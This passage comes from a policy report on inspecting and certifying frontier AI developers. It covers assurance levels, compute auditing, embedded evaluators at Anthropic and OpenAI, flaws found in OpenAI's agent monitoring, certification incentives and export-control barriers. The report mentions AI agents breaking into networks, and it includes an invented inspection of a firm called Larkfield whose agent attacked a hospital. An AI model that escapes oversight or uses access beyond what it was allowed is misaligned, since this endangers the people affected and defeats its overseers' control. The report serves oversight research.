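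The inspectors send the company their draft findings and enough of the evidence for it to reply. Both sides then find out whether they disagree about facts or about judgement. The company can correct errors and supply missing records, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would record its objections and send unresolved disputes to a quick procedure such as arbitration, so that they don't delay the rest of the report.

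The final report should state what the inspectors examined, what they left out and why, how they reached each conclusion, and how confident they are. A pass or fail would omit too much of this. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's assessment of its own models' risks but agreed that the risk was low. A foreign regulator would want to know both, because a poor method might give the wrong answer for the next model.

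### Four levels of assurance

How far a report can be trusted depends on how much the inspectors had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much that was.

| Level | Time and access | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions through an interface, with filters on or off; selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models and anything the company conceals |
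| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | Repeats some of the company's own tests; compares its rules with its practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; white-box access to all models, training data, full computing records | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
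| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced visits, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new techniques and unknown flaws in cryptography |

A level 1 report might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 3 report could say that the auditors see all major training runs as they happen and that the computing records rule out any others. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

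In January 2026 they thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They designed level 4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume that the other might cheat. So the states that trust each other least need a level that doesn't exist yet. Many other questions can be answered at a lower level. To learn how an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal, for example, Australia would have needed logs and interviews, which belong to level 2.

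Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessments fell well below these standards. Evaluators usually assessed a system once, and companies kept updating it without inviting them back. The evaluators concentrated on what models can do and paid little attention to safeguards, management or safety culture. Companies' published accounts often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names, and most of the contracts were confidential. The best examples, including a METR review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, reached level 1.

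### What can be verified today

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief written by a group of independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, examines the same problem from the point of view of rival states. According to the brief, inspectors can already verify some facts about how a company develops AI, or will soon be able to. These include how much computing power the company has, where it is located, how it is divided between training and running models, where the training data came from, and whether the company followed its declared procedures for safety tests.

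Techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party, and often the developer can't verify those workings either. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a company ran a safety test much more easily than they can confirm that the model is safe.

Computing power is the easiest thing to check because it takes physical equipment that inspectors can find and count. They can work out the most a data centre could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieve 40% of that in practice. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they could perform

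10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is the amount of training at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the logs account for only 90% of this, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations remain unexplained. The chips may simply have stood idle. But 10<sup>24</sup> operations is also the point at which one proposed treaty would reserve training for an international consortium, so an inspectorate enforcing a limit that low would need very exact records.

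The records shouldn't come only from the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computers would check for this notice before granting access. The supplier's records would give inspectors a source the developer doesn't control, at least where the two are separate companies.

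Equipment could eventually replace some of this paperwork. Tamper-detecting meters on existing machines could report how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them, but not what the chips are calculating. New chips might be able to prove almost any fact about a calculation without revealing the rest. The scientists found no consensus on whether rival states could rely on such devices. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", so a treaty shouldn't depend on such devices yet. The brief recommends starting with self-reporting and cryptographic records that are hard to falsify.

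### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a model's risk depends partly on its developer, for example on whether the developer monitors every use of the model. Apollo wants to do this kind of evaluation itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

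OpenAI tried a small version of such an inspection between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Two researchers found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is good evidence that access to a company's internal systems helps inspectors find problems.

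On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic first signed up the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead Accenture's part of the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter asking for evaluators with no other significant business with AI companies.

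The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closer to Amodei's promise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The exceptions are customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and model architecture, which Anthropic says it will generally try to share after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

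METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can remove passages that fall into narrow categories set in advance. Other partners have less freedom. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers based on their access and whether they need permission to publish, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

OpenAI's contracts with its four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, followed on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning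 behind it. METR will run two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, as ITPro reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also lists rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

These investigations are serious, but each has a defined subject, whereas an employee can notice something odd in another department and ask about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't meet Altman's commitment. The limits on access support his argument. Evaluators may have substantive discussions only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, must involve management before talking to anyone else, and can't read the company's internal messages. These details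 come from Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which isn't a strong source but draws on reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no established standards for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Employees may be cautious in interviews even with approval to speak. OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an engineer who has read about the case may well say less to an inspector.

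Even full access is of limited use without enough inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. He may be too pessimistic about a team that checks only a few important claims. But such a team can't vouch for the whole company, and it should say so in its report.

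### Protecting secrets, and what it costs

AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, and governments worry about spies. Arms-control negotiators call the usual compromise "managed access", in which inspectors get an answer to an agreed question while the site hides unrelated secrets. Each way of applying managed access to AI also hides some evidence from inspectors.

The simplest protection is to do all testing on the company's own machines. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers used company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them. This arrangement may let the company see the test questions, which is why the Commission can make a provider switch off its logging. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe. Inspectors also have to make sure the machine is running the same model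 customers use. They can compare statistical patterns in the answers from each, but some doubt will remain because the equipment belongs to the company.

The weights should stay with the developer. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and an inspectorate that collected weights from several companies would be an obvious target for hackers. Inspectors lose little evidence during the visit by leaving the weights in place, as long as they can run their own tests on site. But if the developer later deletes the version they inspected, they can't test it to answer new questions, and another team can't repeat their work. To prevent this, the developer could keep a sealed copy for an agreed period, which would cost very little.

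An inspectorate can also restrict who sees the evidence, by vetting its staff and binding them to secrecy. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Companies do something similar during mergers, when a separate "clean team" studies a competitor's books. These restrictions mean that inspectors can't ask an outside specialist about a puzzling result, and fewer people can check their reasoning.

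Restrictions based on nationality make inspection harder for an international team. The June export order against Anthropic applied to every foreign national, even those on the company's own staff. Under a similar order, only American inspectors would be allowed to test the models.

Publishing a short report and keeping the full one confidential protects secrets that the inspectors have already seen. OpenAI received 61 pages from the summer pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal the removed material independently, so readers could not judge how much was missing. Anthropic's terms are better because METR can say publicly that it considers the cuts excessive, though not what they contained. Apollo likewise has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. An international body would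 also have to decide which governments receive the confidential version.

Cryptography can let inspectors check a developer's records without seeing most of them. To show how it used its computers, a developer could record every job and have software calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous hash. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. If the inspectors receive the latest hash each day, the developer can't rewrite the record without their noticing, and the hash reveals practically nothing about the jobs. Months later, the inspectors can choose some entries at random, and the developer has to show them only those. The method can't prove that the record was complete and truthful in the first place, so inspectors still have to compare it with the chips' capacity or with power meter readings.

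A related technique, confidential computing, lets a developer and inspectors run a test without showing each other the model or the questions. Both first review the program that will run the test. The developer then supplies the model, the inspectors supply the questions, and a protected part of the chip returns only the final result. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that customers don't use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection would probably not withstand every attack by a state. Inspectors also learn only what they decided to test beforehand. If the score looks strange, they can't read the model's replies to find out why, so the technique suits routine checks better than accident investigations.

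### A 30-day inspection of Larkfield

Suppose an international body inspects Larkfield after its agent broke into the hospital network, and States A and B both let its inspectors in. All the figures and findings here are invented. Larkfield claims that its monitoring covered every agent it ran internally that month, and that the version it sells would not carry out such an attack. The hospital's government also wants to know whether any other agent escaped.

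The team has a lead inspector, three model testers, two security engineers, a computing analyst and an interviewer. At $2,000 per person per day, the eight people cost $352,000 for 22 working days. Travel adds $64,000, computing for the tests adds $120,000, and secure equipment and legal help add another $64,000. The total is $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 1 audit.

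The inspectors agree the scope with Larkfield on days 1 and 2 and receive the documents they need by day 5. Larkfield's monitoring records show 412 agent runs in the month of the break-in. The analyst asks the data centre's operator in State B for its own list, which shows 431 runs. In the interviews from day 8 to day 12, an engineer explains that one research team still used an older tool that nobody had connected to the monitor.

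From day 15 to day 19, the security engineers search the data centre for the 19 missing runs. Twelve have complete logs with no sign of an escape. Four logs are empty, and Larkfield's system automatically deleted the other three after 14 days, as company policy required.

Meanwhile, the model testers ask the commercial version to attack a copy of the hospital's network. All 600 attempts fail. When a test has no successes, a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of attempts to get the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Here that is 3 ÷ 600, or 1 in 200, so an attacker who made 10,000 similar attempts might still succeed about 50 times. This estimate assumes that real attackers would try the same sort of thing and that the model behaves the same way outside a test. Without its safeguards, the model succeeds in 90 of 600 attempts. The low success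 rate therefore depends on the safeguards, so it matters a great deal whether anyone could steal the weights and run the model without them.

Larkfield receives the draft on day 23 and replies by day 26. It shows that the four runs with empty logs never started, so the inspectors reduce the number of unmonitored runs from 19 to 15. Larkfield also asks them to drop the passage about the deleted logs, saying the deletion followed company policy. The inspectors keep the passage and print Larkfield's explanation beside it.

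The inspectors finish on day 30 with a 12-page public report and a longer confidential one that includes the layout of the data centre. They conclude that Larkfield's claim about its monitoring was false and that its product resisted the attacks they tried. They can't tell the hospital's government whether another agent escaped, because the three deleted logs might have shown it. A rule requiring developers to keep logs for a year would have preserved them, and a second month on site wouldn't recover them.

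## How a certificate would be granted, enforced and paid for

The 30-day inspection found that Larkfield's commercial model resisted attack and that Larkfield's monitoring had missed 15 agent runs. Inspectors can report both findings and leave readers to judge, but a certifier has to turn them into a yes or no that a hospital or ministry can act on, and keep that answer accurate as Larkfield changes its models.

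### What the certificate would cover

A certifier can certify a company, one of its processes (such as testing before release) or a single model. Based on these findings, Larkfield's model might pass, but the company would not.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for overseeing the company rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning while people use them, so a certifier may have no fixed version to test. Ball adds that many rules based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first "reasoning" models, even though these were clearly at the frontier. Overseeing the company also covers models that are never released, like the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

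But a hospital choosing a model wants to know about that model and the safeguards it will run with. The certifier could therefore certify the company and publish a list of the model versions its inspectors have tested. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. A new model would then have no certificate until somebody had tested it, even if its developer was in good standing.

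The certifier also needs an agreed standard, and none exists yet for AI. Brundage and colleagues would keep the standard's goals stable and let the testing methods change. An international body could start with a few requirements that inspectors already know how to check, for instance that monitoring covers every internal agent run and that the developer keeps its logs for a year. Certifying a model as "safe" would be unwise, since no existing test can establish that.

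Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private certification, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that separate organisations build AI systems, test them and set the standards. Under international rules for firms that certify management systems, whoever carries out an audit may not also decide whether to grant the certificate. This keeps the decision away from an inspector who may have become too friendly with the company's engineers or too frustrated with them.

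### Changes, suspension and withdrawal

Most certificates last for a fixed term, which suits a factory better than an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues propose examining management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor anything that changes daily.

It is hard to decide which changes matter enough to reopen a certificate. An accountant can call an error material when it exceeds a certain sum, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. One starting point is the EU Code of Practice's criteria for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Inspectors also needn't wait for the developer to announce an update, because they can use software that looks for changes in the statistical pattern of a model's answers. But researchers have hardly studied whether such software would detect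 a change in the filters around the model, which might be more dangerous than a change in the model itself.

A certifier could give Larkfield rules like these:

| Event | What the certifier does | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Small repair with no effect on test results | Checks a sample of the company's change records | Valid |
| New model, or new tools for an old one | Tests it before adding it to the list | Valid, but doesn't cover the new version |
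| Serious incident | Begins a review within days | Valid, with a public warning |
| Refusal of access, or failure to keep logs | Sets a deadline for correction | Suspended |
| Deliberate false statement to inspectors | Holds a hearing | Withdrawn if the hearing confirms it |

During a suspension, Larkfield could keep serving existing customers but could not present itself to new ones as certified. Without this intermediate step, the certifier would probably do nothing, because its only other option would be to withdraw approval from a model that thousands of hospitals might depend on.

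The European Commission can fine a company, but a certifier can usually only withdraw the certificate. How well that penalty works depends on how strong the developer's reasons are for wanting the certificate.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already get an international certificate for how they manage AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any that it justifies excluding.

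ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. A company instead hires a certification firm, preferably one that a national accreditation body has approved. The firm's auditors read the company's documents, then check whether its staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a further audit at least once a year.

The certificate is evidence that the company has a working system for finding and handling AI risks in the part of the business that the audit covered. The company proposes which part to audit and decides how much risk it will accept. The standard sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities, and auditors don't need to see the model's weights.

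Anthropic received an accredited certificate in January 2025, but this didn't prevent break-ins by its Claude models in 2026. The auditors may have made no mistake, because the standard doesn't require them to find out whether an agent can escape from a test. They might well have caught Larkfield's unmonitored tool, though, because it was an ordinary management failure, which management audits are good at finding.

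### Why a company would apply

The strongest incentive is access to a market. If a country's law requires the certificate, a developer must get it or give up its customers there. An international certifier can't bar developers from a market itself, so governments would have to require its certificate by law. Hassabis's standards body would have this legal backing in the United States if its tests became compulsory, but a new international body would start without it.

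Public procurement requires less legislation, because a government can usually decide what it will buy without regulating everyone else. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They concede that some frontier developers don't sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, for example, doesn't prioritize outside sales. Private buyers could make similar demands. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports Miles Brundage's view that large businesses may want audits for assurance that models work as promised and have no hidden risks.

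American advocates of private certification have put more weight on protection from lawsuits. In Ball's plan, a developer that opts in and meets a higher standard of care can't be sued for damages when its customers misuse a model. California considered a similar exchange. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Legislators later reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then dropped that too.

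The bill became law on 9 September 2026 without its liability shield, as the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, wrongly says the bill failed. California will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, but the law does not require any developer to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

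Under the new law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* takes this to mean that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The wording would also let an injured person rely on a critical audit, which gives a developer that expects to do badly a new reason not to commission one.

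Other American legislators are still trying stronger versions. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut will approve up to five organisations whose certification will help companies in court without fully shielding them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. An international body's certificate could offer legal protection only where governments chose to grant it.

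California's law tells the state agency in charge to accept audits made for substantially similar requirements, where practicable, if they also meet California's own. Mondaq suggests that work done for ISO/IEC 42001 might count after a check for gaps, and a thorough international audit should have a stronger case for acceptance. Accepting such an audit would partly answer an objection from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's concern that separate Californian rules could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

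Insurance could give companies another reason to apply. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether their claimed safeguards exist. An insurer that could rely on a certificate might charge a certified company less. It might also have broader reasons than the company to demand safety. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole street cares that a fireproof house also protects the neighbours, though the house's owner may not.

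A market for AI insurance will take time to develop. CSIS estimates that the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and says it never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers are also trying to exclude harm from AI from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary failures in the use of AI, which insurers can price from experience, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Governments could make AI insurance compulsory, as they have for large oil tankers, which need proof of insurance against oil spills to enter most ports.

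Reputation is the weakest incentive. It attracts mainly careful companies, which expect to pass. Careless companies lose little by not applying. Developers still have some reason to press each other to apply, because one company's accident can damage trust in all of them.

### How medicines and airlines do it

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a certification scheme that depends on procurement. In 2001 it began to prequalify medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so that UN agencies could buy cheap generic versions without judging the quality of each one themselves. Manufacturers apply voluntarily and pay fees in the tens of thousands of dollars for each medicine. WHO's assessors study the data, and its inspectors visit the factory and often the laboratory that tested the medicine on people. Prequalification can take as little as three months if everything is in order from the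 start, but most applications take longer.

WHO prequalification certifies a particular medicine from a particular factory. The manufacturer must report changes and get approval for major ones before making them, and WHO reviews the whole case again after about five years. Makers of generic medicines have a strong reason to accept inspection because prequalification opens a donor-funded market to them. An assessment that WHO published in 2019 estimated that market at about $3.5 billion a year.

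WHO has also withdrawn approval from medicines that patients were already taking. In 2004 it removed several HIV medicines made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy from its approved list, after inspectors found faults in the work of outside laboratories that had tested them. WHO advised countries to switch to other products but not to interrupt treatment where they had no substitute. The companies had new tests done, and WHO later restored medicines to the list. An AI certifier should also plan for cases in which an uncertified product may be better than none.

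Direct inspection works in this scheme because the buyers act together and the sellers need their business. UN agencies and donors could copy it for AI, but their purchases would hardly matter to a developer that earns billions from businesses and consumers. They would need large national governments to buy on the same terms.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade association of airlines, has certified airlines directly since 2003. Auditors check an airline against about 900 standards and recommended practices, in areas from pilot training to maintenance. The airline must correct every failure to meet a standard before it can join a public register, and it needs a new audit every two years. More than 400 airlines are on the register, including many that don't belong to IATA.

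Airlines have two reasons to take part in IATA's safety audit. Since 2009, an airline has had to pass it to be a member of IATA. Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights can also read a partner's audit report instead of sending their own inspectors. AI developers might find a single audit attractive if twenty governments would otherwise each ask for a separate test.

In 2024, by IATA's count, registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 1.70. Regulators can't attribute the whole difference to the audit, because airlines that already had good safety systems were more likely to apply and to pass. They also tend to fly newer aircraft from better airports. Still, regulators can use the figures to test the scheme. Nobody could make the same comparison for AI today, because there are so few frontier developers and serious incidents often stay hidden.

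### When it pays to apply

A developer has a financial reason to apply if

income opened by the certificate > fees + cost of delay + (chance of a leak × loss from a leak).

Suppose Larkfield could earn $60 million a year from small countries that require a certificate and $240 million a year from one large market that also requires it, after the cost of serving those customers. All figures in this example are invented. Audit fees are $3 million a year. Inspections delay each of Larkfield's four annual releases by a week, and each delay costs $10 million. Larkfield also believes there is a 1% chance each year that an inspector will leak secrets worth $8 billion, so its expected loss from leaks is $80 million a year.

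The certificate lets Larkfield earn an extra $300 million and costs it $123 million (3 + 40 + 80). Larkfield therefore applies and is $177 million better off.

Now suppose the large market doesn't require the certificate. Larkfield can sell there anyway, so only the $60 million from the small countries depends on being certified. The costs are the same, so Larkfield would lose $63 million a year by applying. It therefore doesn't apply, and gives up the small countries.

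Free audits wouldn't change this decision, because the fees are only $3 million, but better protection of secrets might. If Larkfield thought the chance of a leak was below about 0.2%, it would apply even without the large market. With the large market, it would accept a chance of just over 3%. An inspectorate that wants voluntary applicants should therefore worry more about its security than its fees.

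Developers would probably also lose less from the delay if the large market required certificates. A week's wait hurts a developer mainly because rivals can release their models in the meantime, and under a common rule they would have to wait too.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the American proposals for private certification, a developer would typically choose and pay its certifier. AI Frontiers objects that certifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient, since a strict one could lose customers. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had a similar incentive, earning millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

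California's law allows a verification organisation to accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state can suspend the organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security. These rules are useful, but a certifier may still write a favourable report in the hope of being hired again the next year.

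Financial regulators often limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI because there may be only five to ten frontier developers in the world. A firm that worked only for them would need seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other kinds of work.

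Ball proposes competing private certifiers, authorised and overseen by the government. He doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and would rather try several standards and ways of checking compliance than commit to one. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. His case for private expertise is fairly strong, given how few officials understand frontier models, but that expertise could be used without letting developers choose their certifiers. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be cheap and quick. If a public body assigned the work according to the quality of past audits, the same firms would compete on accuracy.

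An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator on a trial of 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method alone mattered. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than one of the risk from an AI model.

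Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors, and replace each company's assessors after a set period. Even $10 million would pay for several audits at the second assurance level. Koivula and Tlaie expect an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund. A compulsory fee would be safer, because companies that contribute voluntarily can stop if they dislike the results.

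An international inspectorate could charge developers a fee and send its own staff or auditors of its choice. WHO does this with medicine makers, which pay for their assessment but don't select the inspectors.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers would therefore have a better incentive than audit firms to judge risks accurately, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so public inspectors would still have to examine the most extreme risks.

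### Appealing against an international body

Auditors also need protection from the companies they criticise. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because a developer could sue over an honest report that damaged its share price. They recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. An international organisation usually has much broader protection, since courts often can't hear claims against it. That makes its inspectors harder to intimidate, but a developer that wrongly loses its certificate may be unable to challenge the decision in court.

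The leading American case is *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, an arm of the World Bank that finances private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat. Local fishermen and farmers sued it in Washington, saying the plant had damaged their water, air and livelihoods. The corporation claimed complete immunity, but the Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue in American courts over some commercial activities.

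A developer could argue that selling certificates is commercial, because private firms do it too. The certifier would reply that it was exercising public authority, especially if governments had made the certificate compulsory. It isn't clear who would win. The 1945 statute protects only organisations that the United States has joined and the president has designated, so a body without American membership might be easier to sue in the United States. A body inside the United Nations would be much harder to sue, because a separate treaty gives the UN immunity from every kind of lawsuit unless it waives that immunity.

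The farmers and fishermen gained little from their victory. The lower courts dismissed their case again because the central conduct had taken place in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it a second time. Developers would probably not gain much more from national courts.

The body could instead create its own appeals system. European courts might be less willing to respect its immunity if claimants had no other reasonable way to pursue their claims. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let German courts reject a claim against the European Space Agency partly because the claimants had such alternatives, including the agency's own appeals board.

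An AI certifier could adapt the World Bank's system for penalizing contractors. When the Bank's investigators accuse a contractor of fraud or corruption, a separate official decides whether the evidence is sufficient and recommends a penalty. The Bank can suspend the company from new contracts in the meantime. The company then has 90 days to take the case to the Sanctions Board, whose seven members all come from outside the Bank's staff. The board looks at the evidence afresh, can impose a different penalty or none, and publishes its decisions. If it bars a company for more than a year, four other development banks normally do the same.

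For AI certificates, 90 days would be too slow, since a developer might release several new versions in that time. An appeals board could decide within a week whether to lift a suspension temporarily, then take longer over the full case. Its members would need fixed terms and guaranteed pay so that they could rule against the organisation that appointed them. They would also need access to the confidential evidence. Without it, they could only check whether the inspectors had followed the procedure.

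Patients at the hospital that Larkfield's agent attacked could also have good reason to appeal against a decision to certify the company, but they have no contract with the certifier. The villagers near the power plant were in a similar position. In 2013 the International Finance Corporation's own watchdog criticised the corporation's supervision of the plant, but had no power to order compensation. An appeals board that could hear the patients and suspend Larkfield's certificate would do more for them than the watchdog could do for the villagers.

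## How a home state can block inspection on national-security grounds

A developer's home state can forbid an inspection even if the developer wants the certificate. The United States interfered with foreign testing of American models twice in 2026. In June it barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and by September it was asking developers to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. China kept American inspectors away from its audit firms for about twenty years.

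### Laws a state can use

The United States can block an inspection most directly through export controls. Its regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under the regulations, technology can be released through "visual or other inspection", so if a French inspector reads controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to France. An engineer who wilfully shows it to her without a licence can go to prison for up to 20 years. Permanent residents and refugees normally don't count as foreigners under these rules.

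The Commerce Department can license particular inspectors, but the regulations give it up to 90 days to decide, three times as long as the entire Larkfield inspection. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so a developer that wanted to admit inspectors would have few ways to fight a refusal.

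It is less clear that a developer exports anything when a foreign tester only sends questions to a model, because the model never leaves the company's computers. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. The June order covered every kind of access anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in American use of export controls.

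Officials can't simply declare a private company's weights secret, because the presidential order on classified information lets them classify only what the government owns or controls, or what somebody produced for it. They can classify their own tests of a model and any work the developer does for them under a secret contract. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Foreign inspectors who wanted a complete list of Anthropic's agent runs would probably not get the records of that work. RUSI points out that the threshold for which models fall under the June order on pre-release reviews is also classified.

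Once part of a laboratory handles classified work, the state decides who may inspect it, because visitors need a security clearance. The United States gives clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have mostly declined to review such decisions since. A government can accept an inspection in principle and then block it by denying each inspector a clearance or a visa.

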